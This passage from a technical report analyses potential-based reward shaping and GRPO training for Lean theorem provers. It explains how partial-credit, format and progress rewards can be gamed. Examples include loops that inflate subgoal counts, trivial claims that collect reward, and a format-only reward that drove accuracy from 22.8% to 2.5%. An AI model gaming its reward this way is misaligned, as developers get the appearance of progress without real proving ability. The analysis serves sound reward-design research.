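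Training the potential alongside the policy does not by itself void this result, even though the reward then depends on what the policy did earlier. At every moment of training, the current potential subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every attempt it scores from the same starting statement, so the optimal policies stay the same.

The guarantee fails if the shaping rewards for entering and leaving a state use different values of its potential. Suppose the potential network updates in the middle of an attempt, and its estimate for the current state rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the attempt gained 0.4 on entering the state and loses 0.5 on leaving it, it has lost 0.1 for a reason unrelated to its actions. Müller and Kudenko (2026) avoid this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They train a potential for simulated robots from a small model's judgments about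 which of two images is closer to the goal. After each update, they recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience with the new potential, and they set the potential of terminal states to zero.

Developers can introduce bias by fitting the potential to a batch of attempts and then using it to score the same batch. A large network can memorise which attempts failed, so its score for a partial proof carries information about tactics the model wrote later. This does not change an attempt's total reward, but it biases any credit assigned to individual tactics (derived here).

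A changing potential also alters learning in ways a fixed one does not, as the equivalence with starting estimates described below shows. The objection to learned potentials therefore applies to training but not to the optimum.

### Why valid shaping cancels under GRPO

When γ = 1 and each attempt gets a single reward, valid shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from every reward in a GRPO group. This lowers the group's mean by the same amount and leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so no advantage changes. If every attempt in the group fails, each gets −Φ(s₀) and every advantage is still zero (derived here).

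In this setting, potential-based shaping is safe because it has no effect. If adding a supposedly potential-based reward changes the advantages of whole attempts, developers can conclude that either the reward does not have the right form or the pipeline has broken one of the conditions.

Shaping can have an effect only if the algorithm credits individual steps. Consider a failed attempt whose potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.6 after a good tactic and 0 after a fatal one. The two tactics receive shaping rewards of +0.4 and −0.6. An algorithm that credits each tactic with its own reward reinforces the first and discourages the second, even if every attempt in the group fails.

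Many algorithms instead credit a tactic with all the reward that follows it. Under that rule, shaping adds −0.2 to the first tactic's credit and −0.6 to the second's. Each number is minus the potential of the state in which the model chose the tactic, so it would be the same for any other tactic tried there. On average it favors no tactic, although it can make the updates more or less noisy (derived here). To change the average update, an algorithm has to give extra weight to what happens soon after a tactic. It then no longer optimizes the total reward of the attempt, which is what the theorem's guarantee covers.

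### A "thinking reward" that does not meet the condition

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim the theorem's protection for a reward that they use with GRPO. They trained a model to score the quality of written reasoning, using 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces that all ended in correct answers. They then trained other models with the reward

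r = r_v × (1 − α + α × score)

where r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, α is 0.2, and a sigmoid function squeezes the score between 0 and 1. A correct answer thus earns between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong one earns nothing. They state that optimising this reward preserves the set of optimal policies for r_v alone.

To show this, they define the potential of a partial response as its reasoning score if the final answer is correct, and as zero if it isn't. The shaping rewards then sum to the potential of the complete response minus that of the bare question. They set the bare question's potential to zero, so only the complete response's potential remains. If they also set that to zero, as the terminal condition requires, the whole thinking reward disappears. Their potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which is not a property of the partial response.

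They give a second argument based on the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of the states that can follow it. They subtract the reasoning score from the value of every state. No reward remains after the last step, so the value there must be zero, and the argument works only if the score there is zero too.

As a counterexample, suppose two policies always answer correctly but have reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Both are optimal under r_v, but they earn 0.98 and 0.90 under the new reward, so only the first remains optimal. If neither policy is perfect, the less accurate one can earn more under the new reward. A policy that is right 60% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns 0.588, while one that is right 62% of the time with a score of 0.5 earns 0.558 (derived here). Giving a bonus only for correct answers offers some protection, but for reasons unrelated to potentials.

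The training results also fit this reading. Compared with training on r_v alone, the thinking reward raised average accuracy from 44.0% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics benchmarks, and from 27.9% to 31.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on science and general reasoning. In the Qwen run, the reasoning scores kept rising under the thinking reward but levelled off early under r_v. A valid potential would have left GRPO's advantages unchanged, so it could not have caused these differences. The results are decent evidence that the thinking reward is useful, and also evidence that it changes the objective.

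### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover how quickly an agent learns, what it explores or what policy it has when training stops. Convergence to the best behaviour usually assumes sufficient time, a suitable representation of the state and an informative reward (Devlin, 2013, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). A developer training a language model on hard theorems cannot count on any of these.

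A Q-value is a learner's estimate of the return it will get after taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ added to its Q-values. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and they behave indistinguishably under a broad class of rules for choosing actions. A fixed potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good, which the learner gradually corrects. Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper notes that this equivalence fails when the potential changes over time, even though the optimal policies stay the same.

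Even a perfect potential can be of little use if the Q-values are badly initialised. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square under the best policy as the potential. Every optimal move then earns zero and every other move earns less. But when the Q-values started at 1 or −1, the agent did not settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps. Starting at 1, it had to try every action before it could tell which was best, while at −1 it could keep choosing the first action it tried, even a mediocre one. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took a long time to stabilise, and starting at 0.01 fixed that.

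Discounting can also give the shaping reward for a small step the wrong sign. At γ = 0.99, a step from a state with potential 0.5 earns a negative reward unless it raises the potential by more than about 0.005. When potentials are negative, a step that lowers the potential can earn a positive reward. If Φ is minus the number of open goals and γ = 0.9, going from ten open goals to eleven earns +0.1 (derived here). The discounted total over the attempt is still correct, but a learner that has seen only a few steps is encouraged to open goals.

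Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except terminal states, so that ordinary steps have the right sign given the learner's starting estimates. But steps into a terminal state can then all look very good or very bad, whether or not the agent has succeeded. They say their method is less suitable for short tasks and for tasks where it matters which terminal state the agent reaches. Proof attempts often fit both descriptions.

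*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared the two kinds of shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to walk. The robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with rewards that used the same quantities directly, but the potential-based rewards were more robust to changes in scale. This helps a developer who doesn't know what weight to choose, though walking robots receive dense feedback and provers usually don't.

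Müller and Kudenko (2026) argue that wrong judgments from their image model can only reduce the gain in learning speed and do not risk a worse policy. This is true of the optimal policy, but in a run with a fixed budget, slower learning can mean a worse policy at the end. The agent on the 25-by-25 grid had a potential with no errors.

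## Can proof progress be made into a potential?

Potential-based shaping requires a developer to assign a number to every unfinished proof. The developer can base this number on what Lean reports about the proof. The simplest choice is minus the number of open goals, so that a proof with fewer open goals scores higher. A developer could also count the subgoals the model has proved, or train a second model to estimate the chance that the proof will be completed. All three can be valid potentials if the developer defines the state suitably, but none of them can give a failed attempt more total reward for getting further.

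### What counts as the state

The invariance theorem requires the potential to have one value per state, regardless of how the prover reached that state. If a prover works one tactic at a time, the natural state is the list of open goals with their hypotheses. The number of open goals is a function of that list, but the number of subgoals proved is not. With the goal q ∧ p open, a model can claim `True`, prove it, and delete it from the hypotheses. This restores the original list but raises the count of proved subgoals by one. Rewarding that count therefore rewards the model for going in a loop, as with the bicycle that circled its goal.

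This problem does not arise if the state is the proof text so far, as in Kim and Yun. The text records every step, so anything Lean can compute from it, including the number of subgoals proved, is a function of the state.

Wu and colleagues used a third kind of state. Their HOL4 agent keeps every partial proof it has built, each as a list of open goals, so that it can return to an older one. The theorem is proved when any list is empty. A potential for this agent has to score the whole collection, and an obvious choice is minus the length of the shortest list. In the running example, splitting q ∧ p then doesn't lower the potential, because the older list with one goal is still there. The potential stays at −1 until the proof is finished, so the whole shaping reward arrives with the last tactic (derived here). This potential is valid but useless, since the checked reward arrives at the same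 moment.

### Counting open goals

Let Φ again be minus the number of open goals, this time with γ = 1. The table compares the finished four-tactic proof with an attempt that stops with one goal still open. The final potential is zero in both cases, as the theorem requires.

| Step | Open goals afterwards | Finished proof | Attempt that stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `constructor` | 2 | −1 | −1 |
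| `exact h.2` | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| `exact h.1` | 0 | +1 | (not written) |
| Stop | | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | +1 | +1 |

The failed attempt gets its last +1 for stopping, because its potential rises from −1 to 0 when the attempt ends. An attempt that stops right after `constructor` earns 0 − 1 + 2, which is also +1. An attempt that writes nothing earns +1 immediately.

Under any valid potential, every attempt at a theorem earns the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀). A scheme that keeps the guarantee therefore cannot give one failed attempt more total reward than another for having made more progress, so a developer has to choose between partial credit and the guarantee.

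Suppose a developer leaves the final potential at minus the number of goals still open. The finished proof still earns +1 in shaping reward, but the attempt that proved q earns 0, the same as an empty attempt, and the attempt that stopped after `constructor` earns −1. A model that often fails to finish would learn to avoid splitting goals, even though hard proofs usually start with a split (derived here).

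With this potential, an algorithm that credits each tactic only with its own reward would discourage `constructor`, a correct step, and encourage both `exact h.2` and `sorry`.

### A dead end that looks like progress

Suppose the theorem is that p implies "(p and q) or p". A model can start like this:

```
theorem p_or (p q : Prop) : p → (p ∧ q) ∨ p := by
  intro h
  left
  constructor
  exact h
```

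Lean accepts all four tactics. `left` commits the proof to the first option, "p and q". `constructor` splits that into two goals, and `exact h` proves p. The remaining goal, q, cannot be proved because the theorem assumes nothing about q. If the model had written `right` instead of `left`, the remaining goal would have been p, and `exact h` would have finished the proof.

| Candidate potential | Dead end, with q open | Good state, with p open |
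|---|---|---|
| Minus open goals | −1 | −1 |
| Subgoals proved | 1 | 0 |
| Exact chance of completion | 0 | near 1 for a competent prover |

The goal count is the same in both states, and the count of proved subgoals is higher in the dead end. The second problem gets worse when the model chooses its own subgoals. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a method, used by Aristotle and others, that splits a goal into subproblems, marks each with `sorry` and proves them separately. If one of a plan's five subproblems is false, a model can prove the other four and score 80% on a plan that cannot work.

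Kim and Yun describe their model's attempt at Problem 1 of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for every function on the integers that satisfies a certain equation. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. `omega` failed because the goal involved an unknown function and a choice between two forms of answer, which it cannot handle. A count of established facts would have credited all nine substitutions, which were correct but brought the proof no closer.

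With a valid potential, errors like these don't change the optimal policy. If the potential is the number of subgoals proved, the model earns +1 for `exact h` in the dead end and loses it when the attempt ends. But an algorithm that credits each tactic only with its immediate reward would reinforce the pointless step and penalize the decision to stop.

### Estimating the chance of completion

The third candidate is the probability that the current policy will complete the proof from a given state. If a developer knew it exactly, the shaping reward would penalise a step into a dead end as soon as the model took it. In the example, the probability would drop from near 1 to 0 at `left`, although Lean reports no error there. The probability changes as the policy improves, but the theorem allows potentials that change over time.

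A developer has to estimate this probability, and the estimate can be wrong. *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a related estimator, which predicts how many steps remain in a proof. The researchers ran an existing prover's search on many theorems, kept the shortest proof found for each, and labelled every state along it with the number of steps left. They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict that number. Given only the current goals, it was exactly right 62.5% of the time and off by 5.1 steps on average. When it also saw the earlier tactics, accuracy rose to 75.8% and the average error fell to 3.2 steps. Because the more accurate version depends on the earlier tactics as well as the current goals, a developer who uses it as a potential has to treat the proof text so far as the state.

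All of the training states came from successful proofs, so none were labelled as dead ends. The model still has to predict some number of steps for an unprovable goal like q. In one of the paper's examples, Lean has failed to interpret the theorem's conclusion and shows an error placeholder in its place, and the model predicts one step remaining.

George and colleagues also used the predictions to choose which state a proof search explores next. A search guided by the tactic model's own probabilities proved 41.4% of test theorems. Giving the predicted steps a weight of 20% raised this to 45.2%, but a search guided by predicted steps alone proved only 18.5%. The missing dead ends may be part of the reason, though the experiment does not test that. A bad prediction in a search wastes time, but it can't get a wrong proof past the check. George and colleagues suggest using the predictions as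 a reward in reinforcement learning, but have not tried it. Rewarding predicted progress directly would give partial credit for a model's guess. The negative of the predicted number of steps, set to zero at the end of the attempt, would be a valid potential.

When several goals are open, the developer must also combine their estimates. Wu and colleagues trained a network to score how easy each goal is and added up the scores to choose which partial proof to work on. They treat the scores as log-odds, so a goal with a 95% chance of success scores about +2.9. Adding an easy goal therefore raises the total, although proving an extra goal can never be more likely than proving the original list alone (derived here). Using this sum as a potential would reward the model for opening easy goals. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a different rule in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's olympiad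 prover. When a tactic splits a goal, the search works first on the subgoal with the worst estimate, because the longest branch determines when the whole proof finishes. A potential equal to the worst estimate would give no reward for proving p in the dead end, as long as the estimator rated q as hopeless.

### Paying only for steps forward

Developers may reward only decreases in the number of open goals to avoid penalising `constructor`. Under that rule, the four-tactic proof earns 2, one for each `exact`. A shorter proof that writes `intro h` and supplies both halves with `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` earns 1. Lean accepts both, and the longer one earns more only because it splits the goal first. A model can also earn 1 each time it states a trivial claim as a new goal and proves it. At λ = 0.05, twenty such claims earn as much as a checked proof (derived here).

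If progress rewards come from a potential, they must cancel when a model opens a goal and then closes it, leaving the same list of goals as before. Under Wu and colleagues' progress rewards, the rewards for these two steps add up to 0.3.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* describes a version of the idea that uses ratios, a "state change efficiency" reward. Each tactic earns

max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

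In the running example, `exact h.2` earns 0.5, `exact h.1` earns 1 and the first two tactics earn nothing. The total is 1.5, against 1 for the shorter proof, so the reward again favors splitting. Averaging over all tactics reverses the preference, with 0.375 for the longer proof and 0.5 for the shorter one. Without the floor at zero, the totals still differ, at 0.5 and 1 (derived here). The sum of these goal-count ratios depends on the route, whereas a potential-based reward must be a difference in potential.

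The developers gave this reward only to accepted proofs, so the model could not collect it without proving anything. The model proved 67.2% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts each, compared with 68.4% for the model trained only on success and failure. The gap is about three problems out of 244, which is too small to tell whether the extra reward did any harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

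Asking a language model to judge progress can introduce the same fault. *IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities in Lean, has a model compare each new version of a proof with the previous one. The judge gives 0 for no progress or a regression, 0.25 for a small step, 0.5 for a substantial one, 0.75 if most of the remaining work is done and 1 for a complete proof. It must consult Lean's output, and must not reward longer text or the removal of `sorry` without a valid proof. It is also told not to rate the new version's absolute quality. *IneqAgent* uses the scores to guide a search. If they were used as a training reward, a proof completed in one step would earn 1, while the same proof completed after a small step and a substantial one would earn 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75. A model could also undo a good step without penalty and earn the credit again by repeating it (derived here).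 For a potential, the judge would have to rate each version on its own, which its instructions forbid, so that the pipeline could subtract one rating from the next.

### Scoring tactics from Lean's error log

Kim and Yun base their tactic scores on errors instead of goals. In their main experiment, every tactic in an accepted proof scored 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error scored d₁ = −0.05 and the rest scored d₂ = −0.1. They call this rule first-error propagation.

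The pipeline then subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage at the first token of the tactic. It samples four attempts per theorem. If Lean accepts one, the success rate is 0.25, and the extra term is +0.75 for each tactic in the accepted proof, −0.30 for each tactic before an error and −0.35 for the others. If Lean rejects all four, the ordinary advantages are zero, and the extra terms are −0.05 for tactics before an error and −0.1 for the others. Training then discourages every tactic in the group, but the faulty ones more than the correct ones.

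Attempts that take more than 15 seconds to check get a tactic score of 0. If every attempt in a group fails, one that times out is therefore treated slightly better than one that Lean finishes checking and rejects (derived here).

The scores are clearly not potential-based when added up over an attempt. The four-tactic proof totals 4, and the same proof with two useless lines that Lean accepts totals 6. Kim and Yun avoid part of this problem by crediting each tactic with only its own score. They report that crediting tactics with the sum of later rewards made training less stable. However, a useless tactic in an accepted proof still gets the same credit as an essential one. They report that average output length stayed stable during training, so there is no sign that the model learned to pad its proofs.

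In the olympiad example, the rule gives the worse score to the failed call to `omega` and the milder one to every earlier tactic. Kim and Yun acknowledge that this misses the real mistake, which was choosing a strategy that could not work.

### A potential built backwards

In an appendix, Kim and Yun connect their scores to potential-based shaping. They first describe an ideal potential, the probability that the current text will become a valid proof. They argue that it rises along any prefix without errors and falls to zero at the first error. The fall to zero follows from their assumption that a model cannot repair a proof after an error. But the potential doesn't always rise along a prefix without errors. In the dead end above, `left` causes no error but reduces the chance of success to zero. Their formula multiplies the probabilities that each later step is free of errors, so it omits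 the case where every step is valid but a goal remains.

They do not compute this probability. Instead, they take the scores that an attempt received and construct a potential from them, working backwards. The last state gets potential zero, and each earlier state gets whatever value makes the difference equal to the tactic's score:

Φ(next state) − Φ(state) = score of the tactic

The table applies this to the accepted four-tactic proof and to the failed attempt whose third line is wrong.

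| Proof text so far | Φ from the accepted attempt | Φ from the failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | −4 | 0.30 |
| After `intro h` | −3 | 0.25 |
| After `constructor` | −2 | 0.20 |
| After the third tactic | −1 | 0.10 |
| End | 0 | 0 |

The accepted and failed attempts have identical text in the first three rows, yet their potentials differ in each. The potential depends on what the model writes later, so it is not a property of the state. The theorem requires every attempt at a statement to lose the same Φ(s₀), but here the accepted attempt loses −4 (a gain of 4) and the failed one loses 0.30. These are the totals of the original scores, so the construction changes the notation but not the reward (derived here).

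The same construction works for any sequence of rewards. For the soccer robot that earned 1 every time it touched the ball, the potential would be minus the number of touches still to come. Even that reward can be written this way, so the construction is no evidence that a reward is safe.

Kim and Yun say that this potential respects the order of their scores, which rank success above an error-free prefix and an error-free prefix above an error. The scores do have this order, but the potentials in the table are in the reverse order. Before the end, every state on the accepted path has a lower potential than the matching state on the failed path (derived here).

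Kim and Yun say they offer no formal guarantee that their method preserves the optimal policy. They use the potential as a conceptual framework for designing and interpreting the scores. The evidence for their method is therefore the benchmark results, where adding tactic scores helped in most settings.

Lean's error log can also supply a valid potential. Let Φ be 1 while the text contains no error, and 0 after an error or at the end of the attempt. In the failed attempt, the faulty third line earns −1 and every other line earns 0. In the accepted proof, the last step earns −1 because the potential returns to 0. The auxiliary rewards in each attempt total −1, as the theorem requires (derived here). This keeps the most useful part of Kim and Yun's rule, singling out the first error. The potential gives no reward for a good prefix, and only the checked reward separates accepted proofs from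 rejected ones.

### Models that write the whole proof at once

Many provers get no list of open goals while they write. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), the model writes a complete proof and gets Lean's feedback only after the whole text is compiled. The intermediate states become available only when a parser recovers them from the finished text. A potential can still be valid, because the text written so far determines which goals are open, even if the model isn't shown them. But this setup makes several mistakes easy.

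The records a parser returns may not form a chain. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* shows the parser's output for a proof with three tactics, `intro x`, `rw [h]` and `ring`. The output has four records because the rewrite appears once for the whole tactic and once for the `h` inside the brackets. Each record lists the goals before and after its step. If a potential rises from 0.4 to 0.7 at the rewrite, a pipeline that sums over records will count the 0.3 gain twice. A claim with its own proof nested inside it causes a similar problem, since the records for the inner tactics contain only the inner goal. A safer method is to compute one potential for each position in the text and take the differences between successive positions (derived here).

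Some attempts have no records because the check timed out or the text was not valid Lean. If the potential is minus the number of open goals, the shaping rewards for all other attempts total +1, so giving these attempts 0 effectively penalizes them by 1. To keep the guarantee, the pipeline has to give them −Φ(s₀), or +1, as well (derived here).

Kim and Yun's models write only Lean code, and Kim and Yun leave open how to assign detailed rewards to long written reasoning. A goal-based potential gives no reward for reasoning written before the proof, because that reasoning changes no goals. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* trains a model that can write a draft, read Lean's errors and then write a corrected proof. The second draft starts again from the statement, so a potential based on the latest draft drops back to −1 and cancels whatever the first draft gained. A reward that counts only decreases in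 open goals would not cancel that gain, so the model would earn reward twice for closing the same goals (derived here).

Kim and Yun also had to choose which tokens receive the credit, because GRPO gives each attempt a single score, which would cancel any valid shaping. They chose the first token of each tactic because it usually names the tactic and so determines what can follow. They also tried all the tokens, the last token, and the first token plus those where the model was least certain. The first token alone gave the most consistent gains.

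## What happens when accepted proofs are rare

Valid shaping cancels when GRPO gives each attempt a single score, but partial credit, format bonuses and length penalties do not. Their influence depends on how often a group contains an accepted proof, because GRPO updates depend only on score differences within a group. When every attempt fails, the scores differ only in auxiliary reward.

### How often every attempt fails

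Suppose a policy proves a theorem with probability P on each attempt, and GRPO samples G independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is

(1 − P)^G

| Success rate P | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 31.6% | 10.0% | 0.01% |

Kim and Yun used groups of 4, Milikic and colleagues groups of 8, and Ren and colleagues groups of 32. With groups of 8, a prover that succeeds 1% of the time learns nothing from the checked reward in about 92% of its groups.

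An average success rate understates how often every attempt in a group fails. *LeanGeo* (2025), which describes a system for competition geometry in Lean, reports that the model's success rate on its second set of training theorems rose from 12.5% to 40% during reinforcement learning. If the model had started with a 12.5% chance of proving each theorem, 34% of groups of eight attempts would have been all-fail. If it had always proved one theorem in eight and never proved the others, the average would also have been 12.5%, but 87.5% of groups would have been all-fail. Real training sets lie between these cases (the 34% and 87.5% figures are derived here).

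*ANCORA* (2026) describes a self-play system in which a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. It reports that at most about 3% of groups have any learning signal, and calls the other 97% wasted compute. It also notes that the optimizer's momentum from earlier updates can keep moving the parameters when a batch provides no gradient.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO at several points in training and finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and relative performance. The correlation does not show that all-fail groups cause poor performance, since a weaker model also fails more often.

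### Why the weight cancels

In an all-fail group, each attempt's reward is λa. The group's mean is λ times the mean of a, and its standard deviation is λ times the standard deviation of a. The advantage is therefore

(λa − λ·mean a) / (λ·std a) = (a − mean a) / std a

The weight λ no longer affects the advantages. Suppose two of eight failed attempts each earn a = 0.5 and the other six earn nothing. The two near-misses get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether λ is 1 or 0.01. A group of eight with two accepted proofs would have the same advantages under the checked reward alone, so in this group training reinforces a near-miss as strongly as it would a proof.

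The weight λ matters again when a group contains an accepted proof, because that proof's reward of 1 sets the scale. In the earlier group with two accepted proofs and two near-misses, the near-misses had negative advantages at λ = 0.2.

Under the checked reward alone, dividing by the standard deviation is fairly harmless. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then optimises an increasing function of the success probability. This changes how strongly GRPO updates the policy on each theorem, but not which policy is best for that theorem. The result no longer holds after adding even a small auxiliary reward.

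At λ = 0.05, the serious attempt from the earlier example, which succeeds 5% of the time, scores higher on the mixed objective than the safe routine, which never proves anything.

Suppose the model chooses each behaviour half the time. About 82% of groups of eight contain no proof, and in those groups the routine has the highest reward. Summed over all groups, the routine's advantages push the model towards it about 13 times as strongly as they push the model away. Cutting the weight to almost zero only reduces this ratio to about 12. Even then, the serious attempt would have to succeed about 26% of the time for the two pushes to balance (derived here).

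There is no push towards the routine at λ = 0, but the effect of auxiliary reward jumps as soon as the weight is above zero. A developer who picks a tiny weight as a precaution therefore gets little protection on hard theorems.

### When the weight still counts

Implementations usually add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In the all-fail group above, the standard deviation of a is about 0.217. If ε is 0.0001, λ = 0.01 produces 96% of the full push, and λ has to fall below about 0.0005 to halve it. If ε is 0.1, λ = 0.01 produces only about 2%, while the advantages in a group with two accepted proofs keep about 81% of their size (derived here). A large ε therefore makes the push depend on λ while keeping most of the signal from accepted proofs.

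Another option is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses this version of the algorithm. At λ = 0.01, the two near-misses then each get an advantage of 0.00375, while two accepted proofs in a group of eight would each get 0.75. The average update follows the mixed objective again, so the safe routine wins only if it meets the switching condition (derived here).

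Dropping the division may do little harm. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved results when a noisy learned model supplied the reward, because the division amplifies small, unreliable differences. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference. The experiments did not cover the mixture used in proof training with partial credit, which combines a noise-free verdict with an extra term that may be a poor guide to progress.

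A pipeline can also normalise each reward separately and apply the weights afterwards. *Two is better than one* (2026) does this for two rewards that need no answer key, one based on agreement among the model's answers and the other on the model's certainty. When the rewards were combined before normalisation, the certainty reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell. In a prover, when every proof in a group fails, separate normalisation gives the checked reward no effect and the auxiliary term keeps its weight. At a weight of 0.01, the two near-misses each get about +0.017, instead of the +1.73 they get when the sum is normalised (derived here).

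Kim and Yun's tactic scores escape the cancellation too, because they add them to the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation.

A bonus that every attempt in a group earns cancels, as valid shaping does. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for any constant shared by a group. A format bonus therefore matters only while some attempts miss it, but its effect can then be large. If seven of eight failed attempts follow the format, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, whatever the bonus's weight (derived here).

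### What training on auxiliary reward alone can do

A small open experiment shows how quickly a model can lose a skill when the reward ignores it. The experimenter used GRPO with groups of eight to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model that is not a prover, on 100 grade-school word problems. In one run, the only reward was for putting the final answer between the requested tags, whether or not the answer was right.

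| Training steps | Responses in the right format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 2.5% |

A response counted as accurate if its last number was the right answer. Most of the fall in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, while the training reward rose almost to its maximum. The experimenter ran each setting only once and evaluated on 50 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall from 22.8% to 2.5% is hard to explain as noise.

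In another run, the reward weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Format compliance rose from 39.0% to 83.8%, and accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5%. The model already earned the accuracy reward on about 38% of attempts when training began, so most groups probably contained at least one success. Training a prover on theorems it almost never proves is closer to the format-only run, even if the reward puts most of its weight on the checked proof.

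The comparison is limited because a prover trains on easy theorems as well as hard ones, and groups that contain accepted proofs can counteract the push from all-fail groups. The prover's partial credit may also be more closely related to proving than tags are to arithmetic.

### Statements that stay unsolved

A false statement produces an all-fail group every time it is sampled, as does a misformalised statement if the error has made it unprovable. These statements make up a growing share of all-fail groups as the model improves. Suppose 10% of the training statements have no proof and the model proves each of the others 10% of the time. With groups of eight, unprovable statements account for about 21% of all-fail groups. Their share rises to about 97% when the model's success rate on the other statements reaches 50% (derived here). Late in training, almost all updates driven by auxiliary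 reward alone therefore come from unprovable statements.

Repeated failure does not identify these statements reliably. A theorem that the model proves in 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of remaining unproved after 32 attempts. A developer who deletes every unsolved statement will therefore lose many hard but true theorems, and a collection of unsolved statements will also include false ones.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, collected statements from a corpus of formal propositions that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, had failed to prove in 32 attempts. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on sets of 30,000 problems, with these hard statements making up 10% to 50% of each set. False statements can't be proved, so if a quarter of a corpus's statements went unsolved and 5% of the whole corpus were false, a fifth of the unsolved statements would be false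 (derived here).

### Dropping groups and selecting theorems

The simplest countermeasure is to drop groups in which every attempt fails. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* trains only on groups that contain both accepted and rejected attempts. This rule also removes groups in which every attempt succeeds, where the same cancellation would leave only the auxiliary reward to rank the accepted proofs.

With the filter, the weight matters again. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* sets its format reward at about 0.2 and its compilation reward at about 1.0. Suppose a failed proof gets 0 for compilation, and a group of eight contains one accepted proof, six failures in the right format and one failure in the wrong format. The advantages of the two kinds of failure then differ by 0.58. If the accepted proof were another correctly formatted failure, the difference would be 3.02 (derived here).

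Dropping these groups wastes computation. At a success rate of 1%, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts contains a proof, so getting a usable group takes roughly 104 attempts. The filter also removes auxiliary reward from the theorems where developers most wanted it.

Choosing theorems by pass rate reduces the waste. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* made eight attempts at each statement and kept those with a pass rate between 1/8 and 1/2. This left 3,800 statements for one base model and 1,700 for a stronger one. Training then used groups of 24 attempts per theorem. If a theorem's true success rate is 1/8, all 24 attempts fail only about 4% of the time.

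But eight attempts give a noisy estimate. A theorem with a true success rate of 2% passes the filter about 15% of the time, and then every attempt fails in 62% of its groups of 24. A theorem with a true rate of 1/8 fails the filter 34% of the time (derived here). *Leanabell-Prover* used 32 attempts and kept theorems with 2 to 16 successes, which takes four times the compute per statement but gives a more precise estimate.

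Selection also leaves out the hardest theorems, and the supply of suitable ones shrinks as the model improves. With 32 attempts per problem on miniF2F, the training in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* raised the weaker base model from 63.1% to 68.4%, but the stronger one only from 75.6% to 76.6%. The paper gives the shortage of usable theorems as one reason for the smaller gain. It also suggests that earlier reinforcement learning had already brought out most of the stronger model's ability, but its results do not separate the two explanations.

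### Sampling more attempts

Larger groups are more likely to contain a proof, but the size needed grows quickly as proofs become rarer. Groups need 230 attempts at a success rate of 1%, and 2,302 at 0.1%, to keep the share of all-fail groups to 10%. At the checking speed that Milikic and colleagues reported, checking 230 attempts for each of their 128 theorems would take more than a day for every 20 training steps (derived here).

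A rare success also has a large influence on the update. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a correct attempt's advantage under a two-valued reward is √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁻ and n⁺ are the numbers of wrong and correct attempts. A lone accepted proof has an advantage of 2.65 in a group of eight and about 15 in a group of 230. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes that updates based on so few successes are noisy. With only one success, the model learns from a single text, including any pointless steps in it.

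Yan and colleagues sample another group of attempts for the same theorem only when a group contains no proof, up to a set limit such as three rounds. With groups of eight and a success rate of 10% per attempt, three rounds reduce the share of theorems without a proof from 43% to 8%. At a success rate of 1%, the share falls only from 92% to 79%, so most of the hardest theorems still end in an all-fail group (derived here).

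On PutnamBench, a set of 644 university competition problems, the base model solved 25. Training with resampling raised this to 36, and adding extra updates on theorems that needed resampling raised it to 41. Ordinary GRPO on the checked reward alone reached 27. The comparison favors resampling but is uneven, because resampling used more attempts and the ordinary GRPO run trained on a set with 20% hard statements instead of 30%.

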